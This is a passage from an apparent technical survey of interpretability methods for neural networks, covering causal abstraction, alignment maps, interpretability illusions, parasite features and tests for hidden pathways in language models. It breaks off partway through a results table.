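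The comparison also covers locally consistent abstractions, which make τ explicit and are checked one step of the computation at a time. This catches the idle parts that tests of the final answer miss. But if a network contains two copies of a circuit and averages their results, the local check will often accept a hypothesis that includes only one copy, while the other methods reject it. It seems best to combine tests by changing the value of every role in the graph and resampling everything the graph leaves out.

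### A map that does the computing

So far, each role has had a part of the network to itself. When a role is spread over many neurons, the researcher needs an alignment map to find it. DAS learns a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers use that freedom. They proved that every role graph that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, for all interventions whose values come from real inputs. The proof needs five assumptions:

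- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes it the clear winner.
- The network has room for a separate coordinate for each role, in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate per layer.
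- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

The proof constructs the map. In a simplified version for a single layer, we number each sum by its digits, so 27 + 64 gets the number 2764 and 18 + 11 gets 1811.

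1. The map turns every activation that occurs in an ordinary run into a vector that repeats the number of the input. The activation for 27 + 64 becomes (2764, 2764), and the one for 18 + 11 becomes (1811, 1811).
2. The researcher declares that the first coordinate holds the carry. One can indeed look up the carry there, because the number identifies the whole sum.
3. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1811, 2764). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the inverse map may turn it into any activation that is not already in use.
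4. The two numbers identify both the source and the base, and therefore the answer that the role graph predicts, 81. The inverse map returns an unused activation that makes the later layers answer 81. There are always enough of these, because a small change to an activation that clearly favours 81 does not alter the answer.

Doing this for every pair gives an IIA of 100%. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to preserve information about earlier roles.

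In this construction, the map works out what should happen to the carry, although the hypothesis attributes that computation to the network. The earlier layers only have to keep the inputs distinct, and the later layers only have to turn an activation into an answer. If the researcher claims instead that the first coordinate holds the tens sum, the map can return an activation for 31 instead of 81, and the score is again 100%. A probe that works out the carry from the digits has the same fault, and interventions were supposed to avoid it.

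Causal scrubbing does not automatically protect against this, because it lets the researcher rewrite the network by inserting a map followed by its inverse. With the map above, swapping the first coordinate between sums with the same carry would not change the answers.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can with reversible networks, which are neural networks whose input can be computed from their output. More layers make the map more flexible.

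The first experiment used the equality task from the original DAS experiments, and rotations again scored much lower at the third layer. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network instead of a rotation, scores were close to 100% at every layer. The finding that the two relations are easiest to locate early in the network therefore depends on the kind of map. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still scored above 80%.

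The hypothesis in which the role was the identity of the first object failed, with all the maps staying near 50%. Follow-up experiments suggested that the activations contain this identity, but that the reversible network was too small to use it.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which are available at many stages of training. The models had to complete prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". In the role graph, a single role records whether the second part of the text uses the two names in the same order as the first or in reverse, and this determines which name completes the prompt.

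With flexible maps at the middle layer, models of every size reached an IIA of 100% before training. The two smallest models still could not do the task after full training, and their scores had fallen somewhat by then. The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, even before that point. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only once training was complete.

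These untrained models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem does not explain their scores. No role graph that solves the task can be an exact abstraction of them, because without a swap the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual poor answer while the role graph gives the right one. On a swap between two different prompts, the map can supply the answer itself. Reporting accuracy without swaps next to IIA would expose this problem, though it would not help with a model that solves the task.

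### Rival explanations with simple maps

Even with rotations, a passed test may not single out one explanation. For example, a network might add three numbers, x, y and z, in one step. Its hidden layer copies them, so the activation is (x, y, z), and its output is their sum. One role graph has the network add x and y first, and a rival graph has it add y and z first.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (7, 5, 4) as the source.

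| Role | Direction of the swap | New activation | Network's answer | Role graph's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (5.5, 6.5, 3) | 15 | (7 + 5) + 3 = 15 |
| y + z | (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, 4, 5) | 10 | 1 + (5 + 4) = 10 |

The match holds for all inputs, because each swap changes the total by exactly the difference between the two inputs' values of the role. The same is true of x + z. All three role graphs are exact abstractions of the network, although it never adds two of the numbers before the third. All three also pass causal scrubbing. For example, the total stays the same if we exchange the component along (1, 1, 0) between inputs with the same x + y and take the difference between x and y from a random input.

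The successful swaps correctly predict what happens when someone changes x + y at this layer, but they do not show that the network computed x + y to produce the layer's activation. To find out whether it did, one has to look at how the activation was produced. In this case, the hidden layer only copies its inputs.

Sutter and colleagues cite a more general result by Méloux and colleagues. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that mechanistic explanations need not be unique, because several algorithms can fit the same network and one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it.

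### Restricting the map

The most direct way to avoid the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is to forbid maps that can do the computation themselves. A rotation cannot be adjusted to produce a separate result for (1811, 2764), because once the researcher has fixed the directions, simple arithmetic determines every swapped activation. Step 3 of the proof therefore fails, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to linear maps.

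However, this restriction loosens as models grow. Choosing k directions out of d involves k(d − k) free parameters. That is 64 for 8 directions among 16 neurons, but about 800,000 for a role that takes up 5% of the residual stream in Alpaca. This freedom may partly explain why Boundless DAS scored slightly above the baseline on a LLaMA model with random weights. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that a linear map may also learn some of the task. Even a rotation that computes very little can pick out directions that pass the test without carrying the role, as the next section explains.

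Researchers also need a reason to expect roles to occupy flat subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These counterexamples are weaker than they may seem, because a rotation can still isolate a circle if the researcher swaps both directions of the plane it lies in. Sutter and colleagues also cite recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, which are more worrying because a rotation might miss such a role entirely.

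Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. There is no agreed way to choose between a restricted map, which may miss a real role, and a flexible one, which may find a role that isn't there. Reporting scores for several maps of increasing flexibility is a partial remedy. In the largest Pythia model, reversible networks with only one or two layers eventually reached perfect scores as training went on. One would expect this if the model gradually came to do work that the map had done before. Sutter and colleagues say that the results for rotations incline them to think the model encodes this role linearly, but that they can't justify this intuition formally.

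### Testing on new inputs

Another reply is that a map that works only because it has memorized its training pairs should fail on new ones. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on prompts with one set of names and found that its IIA was low on prompts with entirely different names. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than learning how the model handles names in general. Ordinary held-out prompts had not revealed this because they used the same names as the training prompts.

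But a map can also generalize by learning to do the task. The map for 2764 and 1811 could read off the two sums, work out the predicted answer, and return an activation that produces it. This rule would work perfectly on new sums. The theorem covers every possible input at once, so it still applies to a test on new inputs unless something also prevents the map from learning the rule.

New inputs are therefore most informative when the map is restricted and the inputs differ from the training pairs in a way that matters to the hypothesis. The transfer tests on Alpaca met both conditions, and the rotations found in the random model failed all of these tests.

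### Explanations at different levels

One can also accept that a network has several correct explanations. Describing a computer's bits doesn't conflict with describing the program it runs. The same applies to role graphs. If one graph is an exact abstraction of the network and a second is an exact abstraction of the first, the second is also an exact abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues show that one can build any such simplification from three operations: dropping a variable, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable.

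We can also drop the carry from the role graph and let the ones sum feed the answer directly, which leaves the formula 10t + s. A network that uses a carry therefore fits both graphs, and the second is just less detailed.

The choice of level is not free, however. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden units are

- y₁ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
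- y₂ = x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- y₃ = x₁ + x₂

and its output is (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/2. For (5, 4) the hidden units are 1, 0 and 9, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues simplify this to a graph in which y₁ and y₂ together record only which number is larger, and they present the result as an exact abstraction.

That appears to be a mistake. The simplified graph gives the right output for every ordinary input, but merging values is safe only if the later parts of the network respond to them in the same way. If we copy y₁ and y₂ from the run on (3, 1) into the run on (5, 4), the graph predicts no change, because the first number is larger in both inputs. But the network's output becomes (2 + 0 + 9)/2 = 5.5. A graph in which the two units hold the size of the difference would predict this correctly.

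Accepting several levels removes the conflict between the two addition graphs, but not the conflict between the rival groupings of x, y and z, because none of those groupings is a simplification of another. The theorem also remains a problem. If maps are unrestricted, one would have to accept every role graph that gives the right answers, whether or not the graphs are related, so the map must be restricted before the idea of levels can help.

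## Directions that pass the swap test without carrying the role

Unlike a flexible map, a rotation can't compute the answer to each swap, but a direction it picks out can still pass the test without carrying the role. If that direction is a mixture of two others, the swap may take the difference between source and base from one and change the answer through the other, even if the network itself never connects the two.

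### Three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input, x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and its output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The output doesn't depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is 0 for every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output, so y = x.

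Take 1 as the base and 5 as the source. Their hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction of the swap | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source differs from the base by (4, 0, 4). This difference has a component of 4/√2 along the direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base. The component comes entirely from h₁, but half of the change goes to h₂, where the weight of 2 turns it into exactly the right answer. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the claim that this direction holds x gets an IIA of 100%. Yet h₃ keeps its base value, and h₂ takes a value that it never has in an ordinary run.

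Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. They describe the success of the mixture as an interpretability illusion.

### An MLP between two groups of heads

They then looked for the same effect in the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, the layer 8 MLP lies between the subject-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. The subject-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name.

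This MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers at each position, and a matrix converts them into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The hidden numbers affect the rest of the network only through this matrix. Because the matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, it sends a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The hidden layer can therefore contain many directions like h₁.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn a single direction in this hidden layer at the last token. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names, and a successful swap should make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much the swap reduced the gap between the logits of the two names:

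decrease = 1 − (gap after the swap / gap before the swap).

The direction was tested on prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A second direction, learned in the residual stream just after layer 8, serves as a comparison. The table gives the average decrease in the gap, followed by the share of answers that changed to the wrong name. A decrease of 0% means no effect, and 100% means the model scores the two names equally.

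| What the experiment swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| Only the part that later layers read | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0%, 0.0% | 13.9%, 0.4% |
| The whole activation | −8%, 0.0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

For a prompt with the average gap of about 3.5, a decrease of 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in one component. But when the experiment copied the MLP's whole hidden activation, including any information the MLP had about the order of the names, the odds in favour of the right name rose slightly.

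The table contains two of the checks that Makelov and colleagues propose for detecting the illusion. They removed the part of the direction that later layers don't use, which reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, and they swapped the whole component. They also found that the unused part separates prompts by the order of the names much better than the part that later layers use. Finally, they examined the MLP's output along the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. This output barely depended on the order of the names before the swap, but afterwards it depended on it strongly, with the opposite sign.

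The direction in the residual stream passed the corresponding checks. No direction there is invisible to all later parts of the network, so Makelov and colleagues counted as "read" whatever enters the name movers' queries. Removing the rest made little difference. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. (The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

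### How easily such directions arise

Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever two parts of a network communicate through the residual stream and an MLP lies between them. The illusion requires only two directions in the MLP's hidden activations, and both are likely to exist whatever the MLP does. Changing the activations along the first direction must produce the signal that the later part reads, which is likely to be possible because the MLP's output matrix can usually produce any vector in the residual stream. Activations along the second must vary with the signal, which is likely because the MLP receives the signal as part of its input. Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction that changed GPT-2's answers after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which supports this argument.

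The effect also appeared in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Swapping along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this no longer worked once the ignored part of the direction was removed. Swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

This result also bears on ROME, which edits a fact in a language model by making a small update to the output matrix of one MLP. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these updates have nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, which again depends on a large ignored part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. This may explain the earlier finding that ROME also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

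### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist and will be common in MLPs between communicating parts of a network. But they reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as a real feature of how networks represent information.

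Their main argument is that inputs make an activation vary along certain directions, and nothing forces those directions to avoid whatever later layers ignore. In the three-unit network, every activation is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which includes the ignored unit h₁. A direction that really carries a role will therefore usually have an ignored component too. Finding such a component is a reason to reject the explanation only if we also require all of a network's information to lie in the directions that later layers read.

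To show that the check can reject a good direction, Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify h₃ as illusory.

This calculation seems to be wrong. The swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. If we scale it to length 1, the new activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. But the mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes. The network's single output depends on only one direction, and a swap along that direction always gives the source's answer. We therefore can't use the three-unit network to test whether the check works.

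A second argument holds up better. We can describe the same hidden layer with new axes, replacing h₁ and h₂ with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The activation is x/√2 along both, and the output weights are √2 and −√2. In these coordinates the network computes

y = x − x + x.

The swap replaces the first x, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, the supposedly illusory direction does carry x, but the next term normally cancels it. We can also choose axes that make h₃ the suspicious mixture. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is one third of the sum of (1, −1, 2), which doesn't affect the output, and (−1, 1, 1), along which the activation is always 0. Makelov and colleagues also discuss a change of axes and grant that the distinction is artificial in their toy network.

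Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence:

- **The measure.** The swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large decrease in the logit gap can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could change the answer together.
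- **The facts.** Each direction for factual recall came from a single pair of facts, and the experiment tested it on the same pair. The role graph was also trivial, because it only had to return the source's answer.
- **The spread of activations.** As with probes, a direction that separates two kinds of prompts need not affect the answer.

The first criticism doesn't resolve the main puzzle, since an average decrease of 46.7% from a gap of 3.5 is substantial. The second criticism is stronger, and it leaves the name-order experiment, which uses new names and templates, as the better evidence that the effect occurs in real models.

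### What remains in dispute

The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a single direction gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden layer. They concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the order of the names. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

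They disagree about how to describe a direction that can change the answer but lies in a component with almost no net effect. The MLP can be described as playing no part in the task or as containing two signals that cancel out. In the three-unit network, no swap can distinguish these descriptions, because they are the same computation in different coordinates.

Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation, but they give three reasons to doubt the second description of GPT-2. First, directions that pass the swap test appear even when the MLP's weights are random. Second, strong signals that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common. Third, it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating parts contributed to the task. They also assume that heads and MLPs are natural units of explanation. Someone willing to mix activations from different components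 could choose axes that make the suspicious direction look natural.

The random weights seem the most persuasive of these reasons. If we can find the direction regardless of what the MLP has learned, we learn little about the MLP by finding it. The −8% is also stronger evidence than the result for the ignored part, because it doesn't depend on how we divide up the direction. It counts against the claim that the MLP passes information about which name came first to the name movers, but not against the narrower claim that a change along this direction would affect them.

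Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which every signal at a given position has to pass through. This avoids components that later layers can bypass, but the search can still combine two unrelated directions.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, extend the problem to directions that the network does use, but for different purposes. For example, a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are") might also have a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, which it needs for pronouns. A mixture of the gender and number directions could then make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

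A parasite feature is a combination of two directions that passes the swap test although the model doesn't use the first to control the second. The first, a discriminative direction, separates the inputs into two classes, such as masculine and feminine subjects. The second, a steering direction, controls the output, so that a large enough positive value gives a plural verb and a large enough negative value gives a singular one.

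The three-unit network is a special case, with h₁ as the discriminative direction and h₂ as the steering direction. In other networks, later layers may read the discriminative direction, and ordinary inputs may activate the steering direction. Removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore therefore may not reveal a parasite.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always create a parasite feature under three conditions:

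1. The network has a steering direction for the output.
2. It has a discriminative direction for the input.
3. The two classes are far enough apart, and the activations within each class close enough together, that one fixed multiplier can push activations across the steering threshold in swaps between classes without doing so in swaps within a class. The two directions must also not be parallel.

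The map works by reading from one direction and writing to another. For a single coordinate, the swap is

h_new = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w,

where r is the direction along which the map measures the difference and w is the direction in which it moves the activation. In the proof, r is the discriminative direction, and w is a mixture of the discriminative and steering directions.

Suppose the two directions are at right angles. Along the discriminative direction, feminine subjects lie between 3 and 3.5 and masculine subjects between −3.5 and −3. Along the steering direction, all prompts lie between −1 and 1, and the verb becomes plural above 5 and singular below −5. Let the map double the difference between source and base and write the result to the steering direction.

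- If the base is masculine and the source feminine, they differ by 6 to 7. The swap moves the activation by 12 to 14, well past the threshold for a plural verb.
- If both subjects are feminine, they differ by at most 0.5. The swap moves the activation by at most 1, which leaves it far from either threshold.

Any multiplier between 1 and 8 would work. The map needs no information about gender in verbs, because it only has to turn one difference into another.

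Restricting the map to rotations makes parasites harder to create but doesn't rule them out. A rotation must use the same direction for reading and writing, so a direction with equal parts of the two transfers only half of the difference. In this example the activation would reach at most 4.5, just short of the threshold. The theorem for rotations therefore has stricter assumptions. Here it would require the classes to lie beyond 6 and −6, and it also limits how much activations within a class may vary along both directions.

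The proofs also rely on two things that the listed conditions don't guarantee. The network must give the role graph's answers when there is no swap, and its answers must not change while an activation stays between the two thresholds. For the gender rule, a model that follows English grammar doesn't meet the first requirement, so an experiment on that rule can demonstrate the mechanism but not an exact abstraction.

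### Making gender control the verb

Sutter and colleagues ran this experiment on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The role graph predicts a singular verb after "The man next to the counter" and a plural verb after "The woman next to the counter". All the subjects are singular, so the model should prefer a singular verb every time. The search used 400 prompt pairs for training and 50 new pairs for testing. It swapped activations in the residual stream at the last token of the subject.

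The successful maps were slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activation, applied a linear map to the first two coordinates, and swapped one of the two resulting coordinates. This gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb on the test pairs, with the largest effect at layer 4. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The comparison gave different results in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map raised the odds of the intended verb by a factor of about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps raised the odds by a factor of about 12. Rotations may therefore already find directions in GPT-2 Medium that pass the swap test without carrying the role, a possibility that Sutter and colleagues leave open.

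The same mechanism also works in a more plausible task. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether their sentiment was positive or negative. The search was for a map that made the topic control this judgment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Swaps between topics made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, so a swap can generalize to new words without revealing how the model does the task.

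### The carry in Llama

The same kind of map also passed the swap test for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best rotation in *MIB* had reached 65%. Sutter and colleagues used 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, including swaps like the earlier one, which changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. The map worked best at layer 20. A researcher might reasonably conclude that Llama uses a carry and that rotations were too simple to isolate it.

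To examine this explanation, Sutter and colleagues moved a randomly chosen prompt's activation to each point on a grid across the two-dimensional space that the map had learned, and plotted how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry form two separate clusters along one diagonal, both in a middle region where the answer doesn't change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by ten lie at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

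Suppose, for illustration, that sums with a carry lie at (1, −1) and sums without one at (−1, 1). If we take a base with a carry and replace its first coordinate with the value from a source without one, the activation moves to (−1, −1). The answer falls by ten there, as the role graph predicts. But the source itself lies at (−1, 1), and moving the base to that point leaves its answer unchanged. The swap succeeds only because it lands away from both clusters. (The next section takes up the wider problem of activations that ordinary inputs don't produce.)

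For comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on a genuine rule, in which the subject's number controls the verb's. Here, activations for singular subjects lie in the region that gives singular verbs, and activations for plural subjects lie in the region that gives plural ones. Moving an activation from one cluster to the other therefore changes the verb's number without a separate steering direction.

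They then removed the two learned dimensions from Llama's residual stream at layer 20:

| Intervention | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the two learned dimensions | 98.8% |
| Remove two random dimensions, average of ten trials | 99.12% |

Swapping the learned dimensions is enough to control the answer, but the model can add almost as well without them. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop in performance doesn't fully establish that these dimensions are unused. Ablating random dimensions shows only how little a typical pair matters, so the result would also be easier to interpret alongside the same ablation of a direction known to carry a role.

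Sutter and colleagues found a stronger reason for doubt when they trained the map so that changing the carry would raise or lower the total by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by ten. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every number, even though the carry is worth ten in any sensible account of addition. Since the search can connect the carry to any of these changes, its success with ten is little evidence that Llama makes that connection itself.

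This does not settle whether Llama has a carry. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that causal independence between two directions is hard to define in a neural network. The carry is also a less clear-cut case than gender and verb number, because a carry should add ten. Llama may also store a genuine carry in a non-linear form.

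## Experiments with planted pathways and known mechanisms

Sutter and colleagues had to argue from indirect evidence that swapping the carry in Llama didn't work through the model's own arithmetic. In an ordinary model, researchers can see the network's answer after a swap but can't observe whether the swap worked through its usual mechanism, so they can't tell whether a proposed check for false successes is right. To test such checks, they have modified models to include pathways they can switch off, and have built or simulated systems whose mechanism they know in advance.

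### How swaps push activations out of their natural range

The mixed directions in the three-unit network and the parasite features both worked by producing activations that ordinary inputs never produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions commonly produce such activations, even ones that nobody had reason to suspect.

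Swapping single coordinates between two activations can provably produce a point outside the region that real activations occupy. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, with a source at (1, 0) and a base at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Among shapes without dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every such swap. A rotation doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument applies to the rotated axes.

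Grant and colleagues also measured three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.
- Sparse autoencoders, which replace an activation with an approximate reconstruction.
- Boundless DAS, in the price-range experiment on Alpaca.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that the methods may still be valid, because the effect of the divergence depends on what later layers do with it.

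### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A divergence is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers. In the three-unit network, for example, changing h₁ alone does not affect the output. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, it also makes no difference that a swap has combined a 5 with values that normally occur with a 2.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They illustrate this with a small network that chooses class A if the sum of its three hidden units is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary inputs. The intervention adds the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation to each B activation.

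| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now assigns both B inputs to class A, so the intervention succeeds every time. On the first B input, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. On the second, the intervention works through unit 1, which an ordinary A input also activates.

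As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The network then returns to class B, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the success. The check proves less than that in this example, because the nearest mixture is the plain average of the two A activations, and the network assigns that average to class B. The check also removes the success on the second B input, where the network used an ordinary unit.

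A hidden pathway can also produce the expected answer in one context and a wrong one in another. In an extended version of the network, the altered activation produces class A when a context value is below 0.75, but a third class, C, when it is above that. Ordinary inputs never produce C when the context value is below 1. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would not reveal the error.

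Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss to keep swapped activations closer to natural ones. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the role values the swap should produce, and penalize the distance between this average and the swapped activation. In Alpaca, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the penalty on a small synthetic network with ten classes, where it replaced the usual loss and applied only to the learned directions. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997 under the usual loss. The directions also worked better on a group of classes held out of training, and runs with larger divergence tended to do worse on such classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a small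 divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. They left open how to distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence.

### Planting a pathway that ordinary prompts never activate

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made this question testable by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

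The interventions changed the residual stream at the subject or at the last token. The planted units sat in an MLP two or four layers later, where each one computed

a = max(0, u · x − b).

Here x is the input to that MLP at the last token, u is a direction, and the threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 4.0 and b is 4.3, the unit outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that pushes u · x to 5.3 makes it output 1. An overshoot of one standard deviation typically shifted the logit gap between the two answers by about 3. Liu and Chen confirmed that the pathways did not change the model's decision on any benchmark prompt.

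Each modified model received 24 such units. Half of them used directions along which activations normally vary a lot, so that an exaggerated version of an ordinary change could activate them. The others used directions along which activations hardly vary. Liu and Chen planted four families of pathways, which differ in how the signal reaches the output:

- **Silent** pathways use new units that change the logits directly.
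- **Hijack** pathways drive one existing neuron harder than usual.
- **Distributed** pathways do the same to 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways use 128 existing neurons and keep each of them within its natural range, so that only their combination is unusual.

Because the pathways can be switched off, every intervention has a known label. Liu and Chen call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on. They call it pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin, the gap between the two logits. Suppose the margin in favour of the intended answer is 4 with the pathways on. If it falls to 1 with them off, the intervention is pathway-dominated but not a wrong-mechanism success, because it still produces the intended answer. If it falls to −1, the intervention is both.

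The study covers 928 configurations of model, task, site, pathway and random seed, including runs without planted pathways. Its 1,405,500 interventions include whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and several versions of DAS.

### Distance from natural activations

The obvious check is whether a swapped activation lies unusually far from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured its distance both from the nearest natural activation and from a flat surface fitted to the natural activations around it. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that the distance is larger for a random wrong-mechanism success than for a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

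On the pronoun task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and family of pathways. On verbs, neither exceeded 0.62. A score below 0.5 means the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

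When failed interventions were included, the distance from the nearest natural activation scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying pathway-dominated interventions. But it was of little use on the successful interventions, which are the ones researchers base their claims on. Grant and colleagues had proposed measuring how much the output changes when the unnatural part of an activation is added to ordinary prompts. This measure scored between 0.23 and 0.87 on the successful interventions, depending on the model, task and pathway.

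### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the later layers instead of the site:

1. For each of the two answers, run the natural prompts that lead to it and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its margin, m.
3. Run it again, but force every neuron that leaves its range for that answer back to the edge of the range. Record the new margin, m′.
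4. Compute HPC = max(0, m − m′)/m₀, where m₀ is the median margin on natural prompts.

If m is 4, m′ is −1 and m₀ is 2.5, then HPC is 2, which means activity outside the natural range contributed twice the usual margin. If the intervention only changed something that later layers ignore, clamping makes no difference and HPC is 0. The test doesn't require knowing where a hidden pathway is, so it also works on unmodified models.

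The table shows how well HPC separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, in which individual units go outside their natural range.

| Model and task | Visible pathways | In-range pathways | In-range, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
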